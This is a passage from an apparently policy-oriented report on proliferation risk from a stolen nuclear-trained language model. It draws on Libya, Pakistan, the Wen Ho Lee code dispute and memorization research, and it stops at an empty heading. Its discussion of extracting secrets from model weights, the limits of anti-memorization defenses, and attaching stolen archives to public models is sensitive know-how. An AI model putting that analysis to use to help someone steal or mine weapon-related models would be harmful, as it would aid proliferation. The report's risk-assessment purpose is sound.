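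The foreign expert is a closer comparison with a model because he could answer questions, though he could also work beside the technicians, which a model could not. About a decade of his help produced no working centrifuge. This is only one case, and the IAEA did not assess how good the expert was. Still, Libya's first success came after the network delivered assembled machines, and even then it took about three years. A model that helped technicians find faults might have shortened that delay, but it could not have supplied the missing rotating parts.

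The case for the model as a teacher is stronger. Libya's program lasted long enough to train a generation of engineers, but foreign training was hard to arrange. The IAEA's 2004 report mentions a chemistry course abroad in the mid-1980s, planned to last a year, that four Libyan students attended for three months. A model could have taught many more people at home, in secret and for as long as they needed. However, much of that teaching would have been ordinary science and engineering, which public models now cover well. It would also have needed steady management, and Libya's government repeatedly reorganized its nuclear program.

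A model from a weapons laboratory would probably be strongest on weapon design, but Libya was stuck on enrichment. By the formula in the first section, faster design work would have saved it no time. The model could have helped Libya learn the technology and make better purchases, but it is hard to see how Libya could have used it to build a bomb by 2003.

### What was left to explain in Pakistan

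Unlike Libya, Pakistan had capable people managing its weapons program, whom a 1985 CIA paper described as a "well-educated committed cadre". They had a tested design and could ask the Chinese about it, so a model trained on the Chinese archive would have added little to their understanding of how that weapon worked.

A stolen model would have had one advantage over the Chinese advisers: Pakistan would have controlled it. If Mubarakmand is right that China helped only when asked, Pakistani scientists had to know what to ask, and each question revealed their progress to a foreign government. China could also have refused to answer or ended the arrangement. Dennis makes a similar point about Libya, which he thinks would have been "held hostage by its supplier" for the skills to assemble a weapon. A state could question a stolen model in private, and no supplier could withdraw it. But the model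 could not inspect a badly made part, as a visiting engineer could, or run a new test to settle a doubtful answer.

Many of Pakistan's delays had little to do with weapon design. The enrichment plant, already damaged by the 1981 earthquake, lost hundreds of centrifuges in another earthquake in 1983. The two laboratories competed with each other, and the government distrusted scientists from the Ahmadi religious minority. A model might have helped engineers redesign the centrifuges' supports, but it could not have made the laboratories cooperate.

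A model would have helped Pakistan most after it built its first weapon. Pakistan needed about eight more years to produce one that a fighter could deliver. Some of that time must have gone into aircraft and production, but its designers also had to depart from what the Chinese had given them. From a model trained on the records of many weapons, they could have learned which changes others had tried and which had failed. They could have checked its suggestions against their own calculations and cold tests.

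The designs on the Tinners' computers were valuable for a similar reason. Albright thought they would have been ideal for Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles. Crail writes that such a design might considerably shorten that work. A state at that stage would probably gain more from the complete drawings than from what a model could reproduce of them, at least if it wanted to copy the weapon. The model would be more useful if the state had to change the design to suit its own materials or missile, because its engineers would then have questions that the drawings did not answer.

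## The Los Alamos tapes: the dispute over stolen weapon simulation codes

Engineers who have to change a weapon can answer some of their questions with a simulation code, a computer program that predicts how the weapon would behave. Unlike a drawing, a code can produce answers to new questions, as a language model can. Codes are therefore the closest earlier example of weapon knowledge that a thief could run as well as read. In 1999 and 2000, during the prosecution of Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, veteran weapon scientists gave sworn evidence on how useful a set of American codes would be to another country.

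### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Lee, who was born in Taiwan, worked in the Los Alamos division that handles weapon designs and codes. Starting in 1993, he moved files from the protected part of the laboratory's computer system to an open part and copied them onto portable tapes. Investigators discovered this in 1999 while investigating whether he had told China about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles.

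In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001), Senator Charles Grassley called the W-88 investigation "fundamentally flawed from the beginning". Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, testified that every discussion of Lee's motive came down to his ethnicity. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's former intelligence chief, replied that the department's list of twelve leads also included white employees.

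In December 1999 prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that they never charged him with espionage. Judge James Parker wrote in his August 2000 *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico that the government had never presented direct evidence that Lee meant to harm the United States or help another country. An FBI agent had also admitted giving the court incorrect testimony about Lee.

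On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, which did not require proof of either intention. Parker apologized to him in court for how the government had treated him during nine months in jail, some of it in solitary confinement.

Fox News' *In New Book Wen Ho Lee Says He Downloaded Crown Junk* reports Lee's explanation that he wanted backup copies because he had lost files in a 1993 computer conversion. Seven tapes were missing, and Lee said he had destroyed them. Nobody has shown that they reached anyone else, so later events can't settle the experts' dispute over what a thief could have done with them.

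### Crown jewels or marginal help

The tapes held three kinds of file: the source codes of the simulation programs, data files describing how materials such as plutonium behave under extreme conditions, and input decks, which gave the programs numerical descriptions of particular American weapons.

The best-known claim about the tapes came from Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos. He said at a bail hearing on December 13, 1999, that the files, together with someone who knew how to use them, could "change the global strategic balance" (Specter, 2000, *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*). The Justice Department and the FBI repeated this in a joint *Statement for the Record*, adding that the material represented about 50 years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. Those figures measure what the United States spent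 to develop the knowledge, so they don't show how much time or money a thief would save.

Younger's better argument concerned the simplifications in the codes. Even the largest computers cannot simulate everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to know which details they can simplify. He told the Senate that experienced physicists could waste a great deal of time before they found approximations that were both accurate and fast enough. Hundreds of people had made those choices for the American codes, using data from more than 1,000 tests. If he was right, a thief who copied the codes would also get some of the designers' judgment.

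John Richter, a bomb designer who had worked at Los Alamos for 40 years, was the main witness on the other side. Newspapers had quoted him saying that 99 percent of the material was unclassified. He told the senators that the figure applied only to the source codes, which describe physics dating back as far as the 17th century. He agreed with Younger that the weapon descriptions were not in the open literature, and that some of the data could come only from nuclear tests. But he compared an input deck to part of a recipe, which is useless without a kitchen, ingredients and a skilled cook. The deck gave a weapon's dimensions but left out the specifications, material processes and quality controls needed to build one.

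Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, thought the codes would be of little use to China. He wrote in *Declaration of Dr. Harold M. Agnew* that each nuclear power wrote codes to suit its own materials, factories and missiles, and that "no nation would ever stockpile any device based on another nation's computer codes." He added that Los Alamos had probably modified most of the codes after the current American weapons entered service. A thief therefore could not assume that the versions on the tapes had been used to design a tested weapon.

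The government's witnesses had looked more closely at the tapes' contents. Younger had studied detailed listings of the files, while Agnew did not know which codes were involved. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, testified that Agnew had backed away from his opinion. In *Declaration of Harold Agnew* (2000), Agnew called this account "a bunch of bull" and said he had assumed all along that the tapes held the main design codes. Richter had seen one of the input files and had spent his later career studying foreign weapons. He said that when American designers learned how another country built its bombs, they found it interesting but did not rush to the laboratory to copy it.

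Parker found all the scientists credible and did not choose between them. Their positions were closer than the headlines suggested. Younger accepted that a country would still need fissile material, engineering skills and capable scientists. Robinson agreed that building a bomb is hard even with a blueprint. Richter thought the tapes could shift a regional balance of power, though not the global one, and might matter a good deal to a country willing to pay for the "kitchen".

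They still disagreed about whether the tapes would help a country that has scientists but no weapons yet. Younger believed the tapes could let such a country design crude but effective weapons without testing them. Walter Goad, a physicist who had helped develop the first hydrogen bombs, thought only a group "already deeply engaged in the design of nuclear weapons" could benefit from them. In *Declaration of Walter Goad*, he expected even such a group to gain only marginally.

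The earlier cases give each of them some support. The young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment produced a crude design without the laboratory's codes, so the codes are not essential for a crude design. But the physicists could not tell how far off their predictions were. A thief with the codes might have a better idea of what its weapon would do, which could be valuable to a government that wants to avoid a test. Agnew also said that no country would stockpile an untested weapon, but Pakistan may have done so for years.

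### What stolen information did for China

China's case, which is separate from the tapes, offers some evidence of how much American design secrets helped a country that obtained them. In 1995 a Chinese "walk-in", a person who approached the CIA unasked, handed over a secret Chinese document containing information about the W-88 warhead. Two official studies in the spring of 1999 estimated how much such information had helped China.

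The Cox Report, by a select committee of the House of Representatives, gave the more alarming answer. It found that espionage had saved China "years of effort", as quoted in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The Cox Report also stated that stolen secrets had given China design information "on a par with our own". The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* questions the accuracy of that claim.

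The U.S. intelligence agencies were more cautious. Their *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* also concludes that China obtained at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W-88, and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons, but does not say by how many years. China had also learned from publications, conferences, leaks to the press and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. They did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought China was more likely to use the information to guide its own program than to copy American weapons.

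The agencies' estimate is easier to defend than the committee's. The public version of the Cox Report does not show how the committee arrived at "years", although the classified version may have contained more. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests by 1996, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and so had much less data of its own, which is one reason to suspect a large gain. But the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the nuclear chapter of the Stanford critique, notes that the Chinese device most like the W-88 was believed to be larger and was not remotely a copy. The agencies also saw no resulting improvement in China's deployed forces, but this is weak evidence, since a new warhead may be finished years before the missile that will carry it.

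According to the damage assessment, the information helped China focus on the critical steps and avoid less promising designs. Kurchatov had used the Los Alamos papers in much the same way. In both cases, the gain depended on designers who could recognize a useful hint and do the work needed to follow it up.

Even the Cox Report states, in the overview text published by CBS News, that the usefulness of weapons modeling depends on test data, computing capacity and "programmer expertise". Panofsky adds that the three codes the report named as already in Chinese hands were ordinary reactor engineering programs, available worldwide.

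### Why a code needs a skilled user

A simulation code starts with a description of an object and the conditions around it. It calculates how everything changes over a very short time, then repeats the calculation from the new state until the event is over. Weather forecasting programs work in the same general way. The user has to describe the problem correctly, choose how much detail to include and decide whether the result is believable.

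The last of these is the hardest, because a code can run perfectly and still be wrong. Where the physics is too complicated to calculate, programmers insert values that make the results agree with past measurements. Those values hold only for conditions like the ones that produced them. A much simpler program, one that predicts how far a car skids after braking, shows the problem:

**Skidding distance = speed² / (2 × friction × gravity)**

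Suppose the programmer measured friction on dry roads and set it at 0.7. For a car traveling at 20 meters per second, the program predicts a skid of 29 meters. On ice, where friction is nearer 0.1, the car would slide about 204 meters, but the program would still print 29, and the driver couldn't tell from the output that this was wrong. Someone who knew that the 0.7 was measured on dry roads would know not to use the program on ice.

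Weapon codes contain many such values. Panofsky writes that this limits the codes to particular designs, and Goad quotes Younger's testimony that "it is possible to run [the U.S. codes] and get the wrong answer". American designers learned where their codes failed by comparing the codes' predictions with the results of nuclear tests. Dennis cites research showing that 10 to 30 percent of US nuclear tests served to check the codes rather than to try out a particular weapon. The United States conducted somewhat more than 1,000 tests, so that is about 100 to 300 explosions.

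A thief would get the product of those comparisons without the experience of making them. Goad doubted that even the codes' owners could rely on them for significantly new designs. He pointed out that Robinson himself had opposed a nuclear test ban treaty because the United States would need tests to develop new weapons.

### Code and language model compared

A nuclear-trained language model would be much easier to question than a code, but its user would also need expertise to judge the answers.

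| | Simulation code | Nuclear-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | How a described object would behave, using equations and measured data | A likely continuation of a text, using patterns learned from other texts |
| Skill needed to get an answer | Setting up a valid problem and choosing suitable approximations | Asking a question in ordinary language |
| Skill needed to judge the answer | Knowing how earlier predictions compared with tests | Knowing enough physics to check it, or having another source |
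| Whether it explains itself | A programmer can read every step, but often not the reason for it | It explains on request, but the explanation may be invented |
| How errors show | Sometimes as a crash or an impossible result, often as a plausible number | Usually as a fluent, plausible statement, which may change with the wording of the question |

A simulation code is more useful than a language model to a team that already knows what it wants to calculate. The same inputs always give the same result, so the team can change one input and see exactly what difference it makes. A language model is better at helping people work out what to ask, but it cannot replace the tables of measured data that came with the codes, because it may not reproduce the numbers exactly even if it has learned from them.

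A stolen code is also easier to search for sabotage than a language model. Agnew warned that stolen codes might contain deliberate "viruses" that would make the resulting weapon defective. Finding one among hundreds of thousands of lines would be slow, but a thief can read those lines in a way that isn't possible with a model's weights.

The physics models that the laboratories are planning for the Genesis Mission would fall between the two, because they imitate a code's results but have no readable steps and cannot answer questions about them. A thief would struggle to tell which problems such a model had been trained on, and therefore where its results become unreliable. The original code would be safer to rely on if the thief had enough computing power to run it.

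### If a model could explain the codes

Younger suggested that a foreign group could train itself by studying the codes. Goad called this "particularly inefficient", because the basic science was in the literature and tracing through so many lines of code would be a severe drain on a small group. This objection is much weaker now that public AI models can explain what each part of an unfamiliar program does and trace where a number comes from.

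How much time a model would save depends on the size of the team. Suppose, for illustration, that a code has 300,000 lines and that a physicist can understand 50 lines an hour. Reading the code would take 6,000 hours, or about three person-years. Three physicists would need a year, and thirty would need about five weeks. If a model cut the work by 90 percent, the small team would save almost eleven months and the large one about a month. Like any time saved on design, this would bring a weapon closer only if the design was holding up the program.

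Goad's other objections would still apply even if the thief had a perfect explanation of every line. The codes would suit American materials and factories better than the thief's. Scientists would still have to balance reliability against cost, safety and the materials available. The code also may not record why a programmer chose a particular value, or which test later showed that it was wrong.

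A nuclear-trained model could help with the last of these if its training text included the laboratories' reports on their codes. It might warn a user that an approximation had failed for a certain kind of problem. This is the strongest reason for a thief who already has the codes to want the model too. But, as with other laboratory records, a thief who had the reports could search them with a public model instead.

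For an established nuclear power, the combination would mostly save time in understanding how American designers think. Such a country has its own codes, and its designers can already read foreign ones. It might gain more from the weapon descriptions, which Younger thought could expose weaknesses in American weapons.

A state with a large civil nuclear program and no weapons would probably gain most. It has physicists and computers but no test data, and it could not easily test a weapon in secret. The tapes would have supplied some of that data, and a model could help its scientists learn to use the codes faster. They could also check many of the model's explanations against published science. The state might end up more confident in an untested weapon, even if it didn't build one any sooner.

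A state with little expertise would be able to learn from the model at its own pace, but its scientists would have trouble noticing when they had used a code outside the conditions where it is valid. A non-state group would learn to simulate a weapon but would lack the nuclear material to build it.

An AI model could also run the codes, setting up problems and comparing hundreds of results. That would let a small team do much more, but it could give the team false confidence if the model had learned from the same laboratories that wrote the codes. The laboratories' mistakes could then appear in both the calculation and the model's assessment of it.

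## Experiments on what training leaves in a model's weights

A proliferator could use a stolen language model to learn the result of an old test, or that an approximation had failed, only if training had left enough of that information in the model's weights. No public experiment has tested this with nuclear weapons data. But researchers have trained models on harmless text whose contents they knew, such as invented biographies and phone numbers, and then checked which information they could recover from the models.

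### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and three other details. They chose most of the details at random, so they could calculate from a model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. After enough training, the models held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

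Other experiments give different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings, which have no pattern for a model to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits with random labels. Nobody knows the right figure for laboratory reports, but in all three experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

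Models need a lot of repetition to fill that capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The repetitions can come from different texts, so if forty reports in the archive state the same fact, a single pass through the archive exposes the model to it forty times.

Useless text in the training data can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it, even with 100 exposures to each useful fact. With 1,000 exposures, the junk did little harm. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a label at the start of every useful text, much like a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned on their own to store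 more knowledge from the labeled text.

### An archive of ten million pages

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on an archive of 10 million pages with 500 words each. That is 5 billion words, or about 6.7 billion tokens and 27 billion characters. English is so predictable that good compression can store it in about one bit per character. If technical reports compress as well, storing the archive's exact wording would take about 27 billion bits.

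The facts alone take up much less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.68 bits per word. At that rate, the archive would contain about 3.4 billion bits of facts. Tables of measurements would raise the figure, because numbers are harder to predict than prose.

| | Assumption | Billions of bits |
|---|---|---|
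| Archive, exact wording | 1 bit per character | 27 |
| Archive, facts only | 0.68 bits per word | 3.4 |
| Model, capacity for random strings | 3.6 bits per parameter | 252 |
| Model, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 bits per parameter | 140 |
| Model, facts seen 100 times | 1 bit per parameter | 70 |
| Model, capacity for random labels | 0.8 bits per parameter | 56 |
| Model, facts seen 100 times among junk | 0.05 bits per parameter | 3.5 |

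In most of these rows, the model has more capacity than the archive needs. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it could hold the archive's full wording twice. But the base model has already used some of its capacity for public text, and nobody knows how much is left. The last row may be closer to a real nuclear-trained model, because the archive would be a tiny share of its training text. In that row, the capacity is barely enough for the facts. All of these rates come from much smaller models trained from scratch, so they are only a rough guide to how much a large model would store through fine-tuning.

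Too few exposures is a more serious problem than too little capacity. Carlson's team trained on its public test papers twice. If a laboratory did the same with this archive, the model would see a fact in fifty reports 100 times and a measurement in one memo twice. It would probably learn the fact but not the measurement, even with plenty of unused capacity. For comparison, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would require a model with about one trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

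This matters to a proliferator because the facts that a laboratory repeats most often include basic ones, which a competent foreign program may already have worked out. A result that only one team obtained is more likely to be new to the thief, but it is also less likely to be retained in the weights.

A laboratory could make more passes over the data, but this would make memorization more likely, and the laboratory hopes the model can understand the data without memorizing it. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized small datasets completely and began to learn general patterns only when the data exceeded the models' capacity. A fine-tuned model already knows many general patterns from its earlier training, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, limited capacity is unlikely to make a large model lose the details of a comparatively small archive that it reads repeatedly.

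### Repetition and timing

Phone numbers are a useful stand-in for secret measurements because nobody can guess one from the surrounding text. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, placed phone numbers and email addresses in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times and trained four models on the data for three passes. They then gave each model the text that preceded a value and checked whether it produced that value.

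One experiment varied how often the same 50 values appeared in the training data of a model with 2 billion parameters. The model produced none of the values when they appeared once, 36 percent when they appeared five times, 90 percent at ten times and 98 percent at fifty. The number of appearances needed varied a good deal between models. At ten appearances, a second model produced 64 percent of the values and a third model produced almost none.

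Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted passages up to 256 times each. The larger models memorized more at the same number of repeats. A 70-billion-parameter model might therefore keep some facts that Noor and colleagues' models lost, although neither experiment shows how many.

Wei and colleagues also found that a text's share of the training data affects how well a model retains it. Models trained on 100 billion tokens retained the inserted passages better than models trained on 500 billion, although the passages appeared equally often in both datasets. Timing also had a strong effect: a model did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, while one trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than one trained on them throughout.

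Fine-tuning on a secret archive meets both conditions for good recall, since the archive comes last and makes up much of the text at that stage. But later training on other material could erase some of what the model had learned, so a thief who took a newer version might not get everything an older one contained.

Models can learn facts from repeated text even when the wording varies. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply personal details. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than the model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times. A weapons archive with many different reports on the same subject would also repeat facts in varied wording.

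Training on successive revisions of a report would also strengthen a model's memory of it. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which near-duplicates added about 80% as much to memorization as exact copies did. But revisions often correct a number, so a model could remember a sentence well and still give the number from an earlier draft.

How much a questioner gets from a model also depends on what they already know. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a biography that had appeared 16 times in training, the 8-billion-parameter model identified the missing details with almost perfect accuracy. It did much worse when given only the name. An expert who already knows most of what a report contains would probably get more from a stolen model than a beginner who knows only its subject.

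### Attempts to prevent recall

An owner can train a model in ways that make it remember less. Noor and colleagues tried a method that limits the effect of any one example and adds random noise during training. Their models reproduced none of the phone numbers or email addresses, even those that had appeared fifty times. But the models also became less capable. One model's accuracy on a test of logical relations between sentences fell from 79 percent to 47 percent, where guessing would give about 33 percent. A weapons laboratory would be reluctant to accept such a loss in a model meant for technical work.

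A less demanding method is to not train the model to predict some of the tokens in each text, so that it cannot learn long unbroken passages. *Apertus* (2025) used this method on open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and reported that neither could recite texts that had appeared up to 128 times in training. However, the test looked for exact wording, and a model that cannot recite a report might still answer questions about it, as the models trained on reworded biographies did. The weapons laboratories could therefore build a model that does not reproduce their documents but is still worth stealing.

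After a theft, the owner would want to know which secrets the model could reveal. Noor and colleagues tested whether three statistical scores that researchers use to detect memorization could predict which values a model would reproduce. The scores rated between 0.54 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The owner would therefore have to test important facts one by one. Even if the model did not reveal a fact when tested, that would not prove the fact was safe, since a differently worded question might elicit it.

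### Books that survive almost whole

Models retain some texts far better than these averages suggest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. Llama 3.1 70B, from the same family as Chandler's original base models, had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. But it could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled at random from the whole collection.

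For most of the 200 books, the model could reproduce less than 2 percent of the text. To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, the researchers tested books published after the Llama models' training ended. In those books, they found nothing the models could reproduce except copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many places.

Models probably memorize famous books because the internet is full of copies and quotations. An experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this explanation. They inserted passages from popular and obscure books into training data equally often, and the models memorized both almost equally well. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training, also concludes that models need substantial repetition to memorize a text word for word.

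In a weapons archive, a handbook that hundreds of reports quote might be the equivalent of a famous novel. A thief might recover much of it from a stolen model, which would be a serious loss. An ordinary report that nobody quoted would be more like an obscure novel, and the thief would recover a few fragments at most. Laboratories could reduce this risk by removing repeated passages before training. *Merlin* cites a study in which doing so cut word-for-word memorization by about a factor of ten.

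Counting only exact matches understates what models retain. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted passages with up to five small changes, and found some that exact matching had missed completely. A passage with a few changed words is still a copy for copyright purposes, but one changed digit in an engineering document could make the passage useless, or even harmful if the reader trusts it.

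### Facts that no document states

A model would have an advantage over documents if it could learn facts from an archive that no single document in it contained. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five experiments on this ability. In the best known, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from known cities to a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away. When the researchers asked what the place was, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food.

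The model had combined about 5,000 separate statements about each place. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on coin flip results. The models learned to distinguish a coin that landed heads 70 percent of the time from one that landed heads 80 percent of the time, though they often answered inaccurately when asked about it directly. Telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples.

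These results support the idea that a model could learn some of a weapon designer's judgment from a long record of predictions and test results. But the researchers designed each dataset around a few hidden facts and gave the models thousands of clean examples. A real archive mixes many subjects, contains contradictions and may include only a few dozen relevant cases.

Performance also fell as the hidden patterns became more complex. The models could describe simple arithmetic rules, such as adding 14, but struggled with longer ones. When the examples came from two unnamed rules, they identified the pair poorly, though better than chance. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That judgment is more than two years old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them,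 so today's much stronger models could probably infer more.

### Combining two facts

Combining two facts ought to be easier than finding a pattern in thousands. For example, someone asking about a part might need both a report that lists the batch it came from and another that records that the batch was faulty.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented people to test whether models can combine facts they learned separately. They taught several models, including GPT-4o, that Russ was married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a town called Showing. The models learned both facts, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without it.

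The models could also combine two facts without written steps when both had appeared in the same training document or in the question itself. They often succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin, a fictional person, liked Python best of all programming languages could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

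A nuclear-trained model should therefore be fairly good at combining a secret with a well-known fact from physics or engineering. It would have more trouble combining two secrets from different files, unless it reasoned in writing. Current models routinely reason in writing, which reduces the problem when a user asks a clear question. It helps less with connections that nobody thinks to ask about, because nothing prompts the model to write down either fact.

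Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small models they trained from scratch. A language model processes a question through a sequence of layers. In their models, the lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate answer (Hay, in the earlier example). The upper layers had learned to state an answer already worked out, but not to look up another fact about it. The models succeeded only when the second fact had also appeared in two-step examples during training. They did much better when the researchers sent the information through the same layers twice, so a different design may avoid the problem.

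Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same weakness in larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, even when both facts were in the text they were given. The models read a few short sentences about people's birth years, some of them indirect, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to complete a sentence with Bob's year. None of them reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50 percent accuracy, against 33 percent for a random guess, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The models had not yet had the later training that usually improves reasoning, which may be why they did worse than Balesni and colleagues' models.

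Much larger models may be better at this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that models get steadily better with size at drawing conclusions from a single fact in their training data, but still struggle to chain several facts together. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between written and unwritten reasoning was narrowing as models grew. The laboratories' completed federated models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is about the size of the models in which the experiments found the weakness.

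### Answers that a thief cannot check

Every researcher in these studies could compare the model's answer with the original text. Someone who stole only the model would not have that text, and language models keep generating text beyond what they have memorized. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models reproduced thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel almost exactly. They also produced passages that used a book's characters and plot but did not match its text. A reader with the novel can tell the copied passages from the invented ones, but to someone with only a stolen weapons model, both would look like laboratory prose.

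Fine-tuning on new facts could make this worse. It trains the model to answer confidently about things it did not know before, and the model may then answer just as confidently about things it never learned. Training can also leave misleading traces of what the model did see. Wei and colleagues put questions from a language test into the training text in one format and later asked them in another. The models did worse on those questions than on questions they had never seen.

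Even a correct answer may not come from the archive. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large enough collection of text without duplicates, the models completed passages from the collection no more often than passages they had never read, so their correct completions came from a general ability to predict text. A nuclear-trained model could likewise produce a correct sentence about a weapon from public physics alone. Such an answer would still help a user who did not know the physics, but it would not be a secret, and a public model might have given the same one.

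Small error rates add up when a task needs many exact figures. If a model gets each of 20 figures right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. On average one figure is wrong, and the user does not know which. A user with the documents could look up all 20.

A good physicist could catch some errors by calculation, but only where physics allows a narrow range of answers. It is harder to check a measured property of a material, or a value that a designer chose from several that would have worked. The thief would have to repeat the measurement or test the choice, which would use up some of the time the theft was supposed to save.

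An uncertain answer can still help a proliferator decide what to try first, which was one of Kurchatov's main uses for the stolen papers. It would help much less with his other use, checking his theorists' results.

### Stolen documents with a public model attached

The best argument against the stolen model is that a thief with the documents can use a model too, for example by connecting the documents to an open-weight model through retrieval. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) explains that a model with access to documents can usually search and reason for as long as it needs, while a model without access has to rely on what it learned in training. Its example of a model without access is one that an organization keeps fine-tuning on internal documents for its staff.

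Noor and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model could not produce any of the 50 values that had appeared only once in its training data. A document search can find a value from a single copy, and it also shows the source.

Retrieval also helps a model combine facts. The same models that could not connect two facts from separate training documents without writing out their reasoning could do so when both facts were in the question. Retrieval supplies both facts if the search finds both pages. Sometimes it misses the second because that report uses a different name for the same thing, but a model that reads the first page can use what it learns there to search again.

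*Connecting the Dots* gives the best evidence that training has an advantage over retrieval. When the researchers put up to 200 of the relevant examples in the question instead of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them, the model did worse on every task they compared, and adding more examples hardly helped. This suggests that a model trained on an archive might detect a pattern across thousands of records that another model would miss when given a small selection.

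That comparison put the model that read the examples at a disadvantage, however. It could not write out its reasoning, it could take in only a limited amount of text, and the researchers had chosen tasks that would show what fine-tuning could do. A person could find City 50337 on a map using as few as three of the distance records, and a current AI model could do the same by writing a short program. Once a thief knows what to look for, the records are more useful than a model that names the right city 56 percent of the time.

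The thief could also train a model on the stolen documents. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens at about $100,000. The imaginary archive has 6.7 billion tokens. If cost is proportional to both the amount of text and the number of parameters, one pass through the archive would cost about $700 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $6,000 for a 70-billion-parameter one. A hundred passes with the larger model would cost about $600,000. Staff, failed attempts and preparing the text would add to this, but a state could easily afford it, and it could still check the model's answers against the archive.

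### What the stolen model would still add

A proliferator could cheaply replace the computing that went into a stolen model, but might find it harder to replace its owners' judgment about the archive. Laboratory staff know which reports are reliable and which were overturned by later work. They can leave out poor material or label the best material, which made a large difference in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Rewriting text also helps. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia results in which models trained on filtered and rewritten web pages scored on average 3 points higher than models trained on one collection that was only filtered, and 7 points higher than models trained on another.

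A thief with an unsorted archive would have to prepare it without the owners' help. Public models could help to clean and summarize the text, but they could not identify which of two conflicting reports the laboratory believed. The owners' preparation would help a beginner most, because experts could settle more of these conflicts themselves.

If the staff drop failed designs and superseded reports from the training data to make the model more accurate, the model will not learn why those ideas failed. The documents would still contain that valuable record.

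As with Chandler, a model's greatest advantage may be that it covers archives the thief could never reach. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects that a model trained on an AI company's internal documents could reveal its trade secrets, but points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well. This is plausible for a company that keeps both on the same network. It is less convincing for a model that carries traces of three laboratories' archives, since a thief at one laboratory may have no way into the other two.

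For archives the thief cannot reach, the model is the only source, even though its answers are unreliable. The experiments suggest that the thief could recover facts that the other laboratories repeated often, parts of their most-copied documents and perhaps some general patterns. Most results that appeared in only one report would be missing.

A thief who had one laboratory's documents as well as the joint model would be better off, because comparing the model's answers with those documents would show roughly how often it was wrong on the subjects they covered. That error rate would be an uncertain guide to other subjects, because the model may have learned one archive better than another.

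## Trials of AI help with nuclear questions and hands-on work

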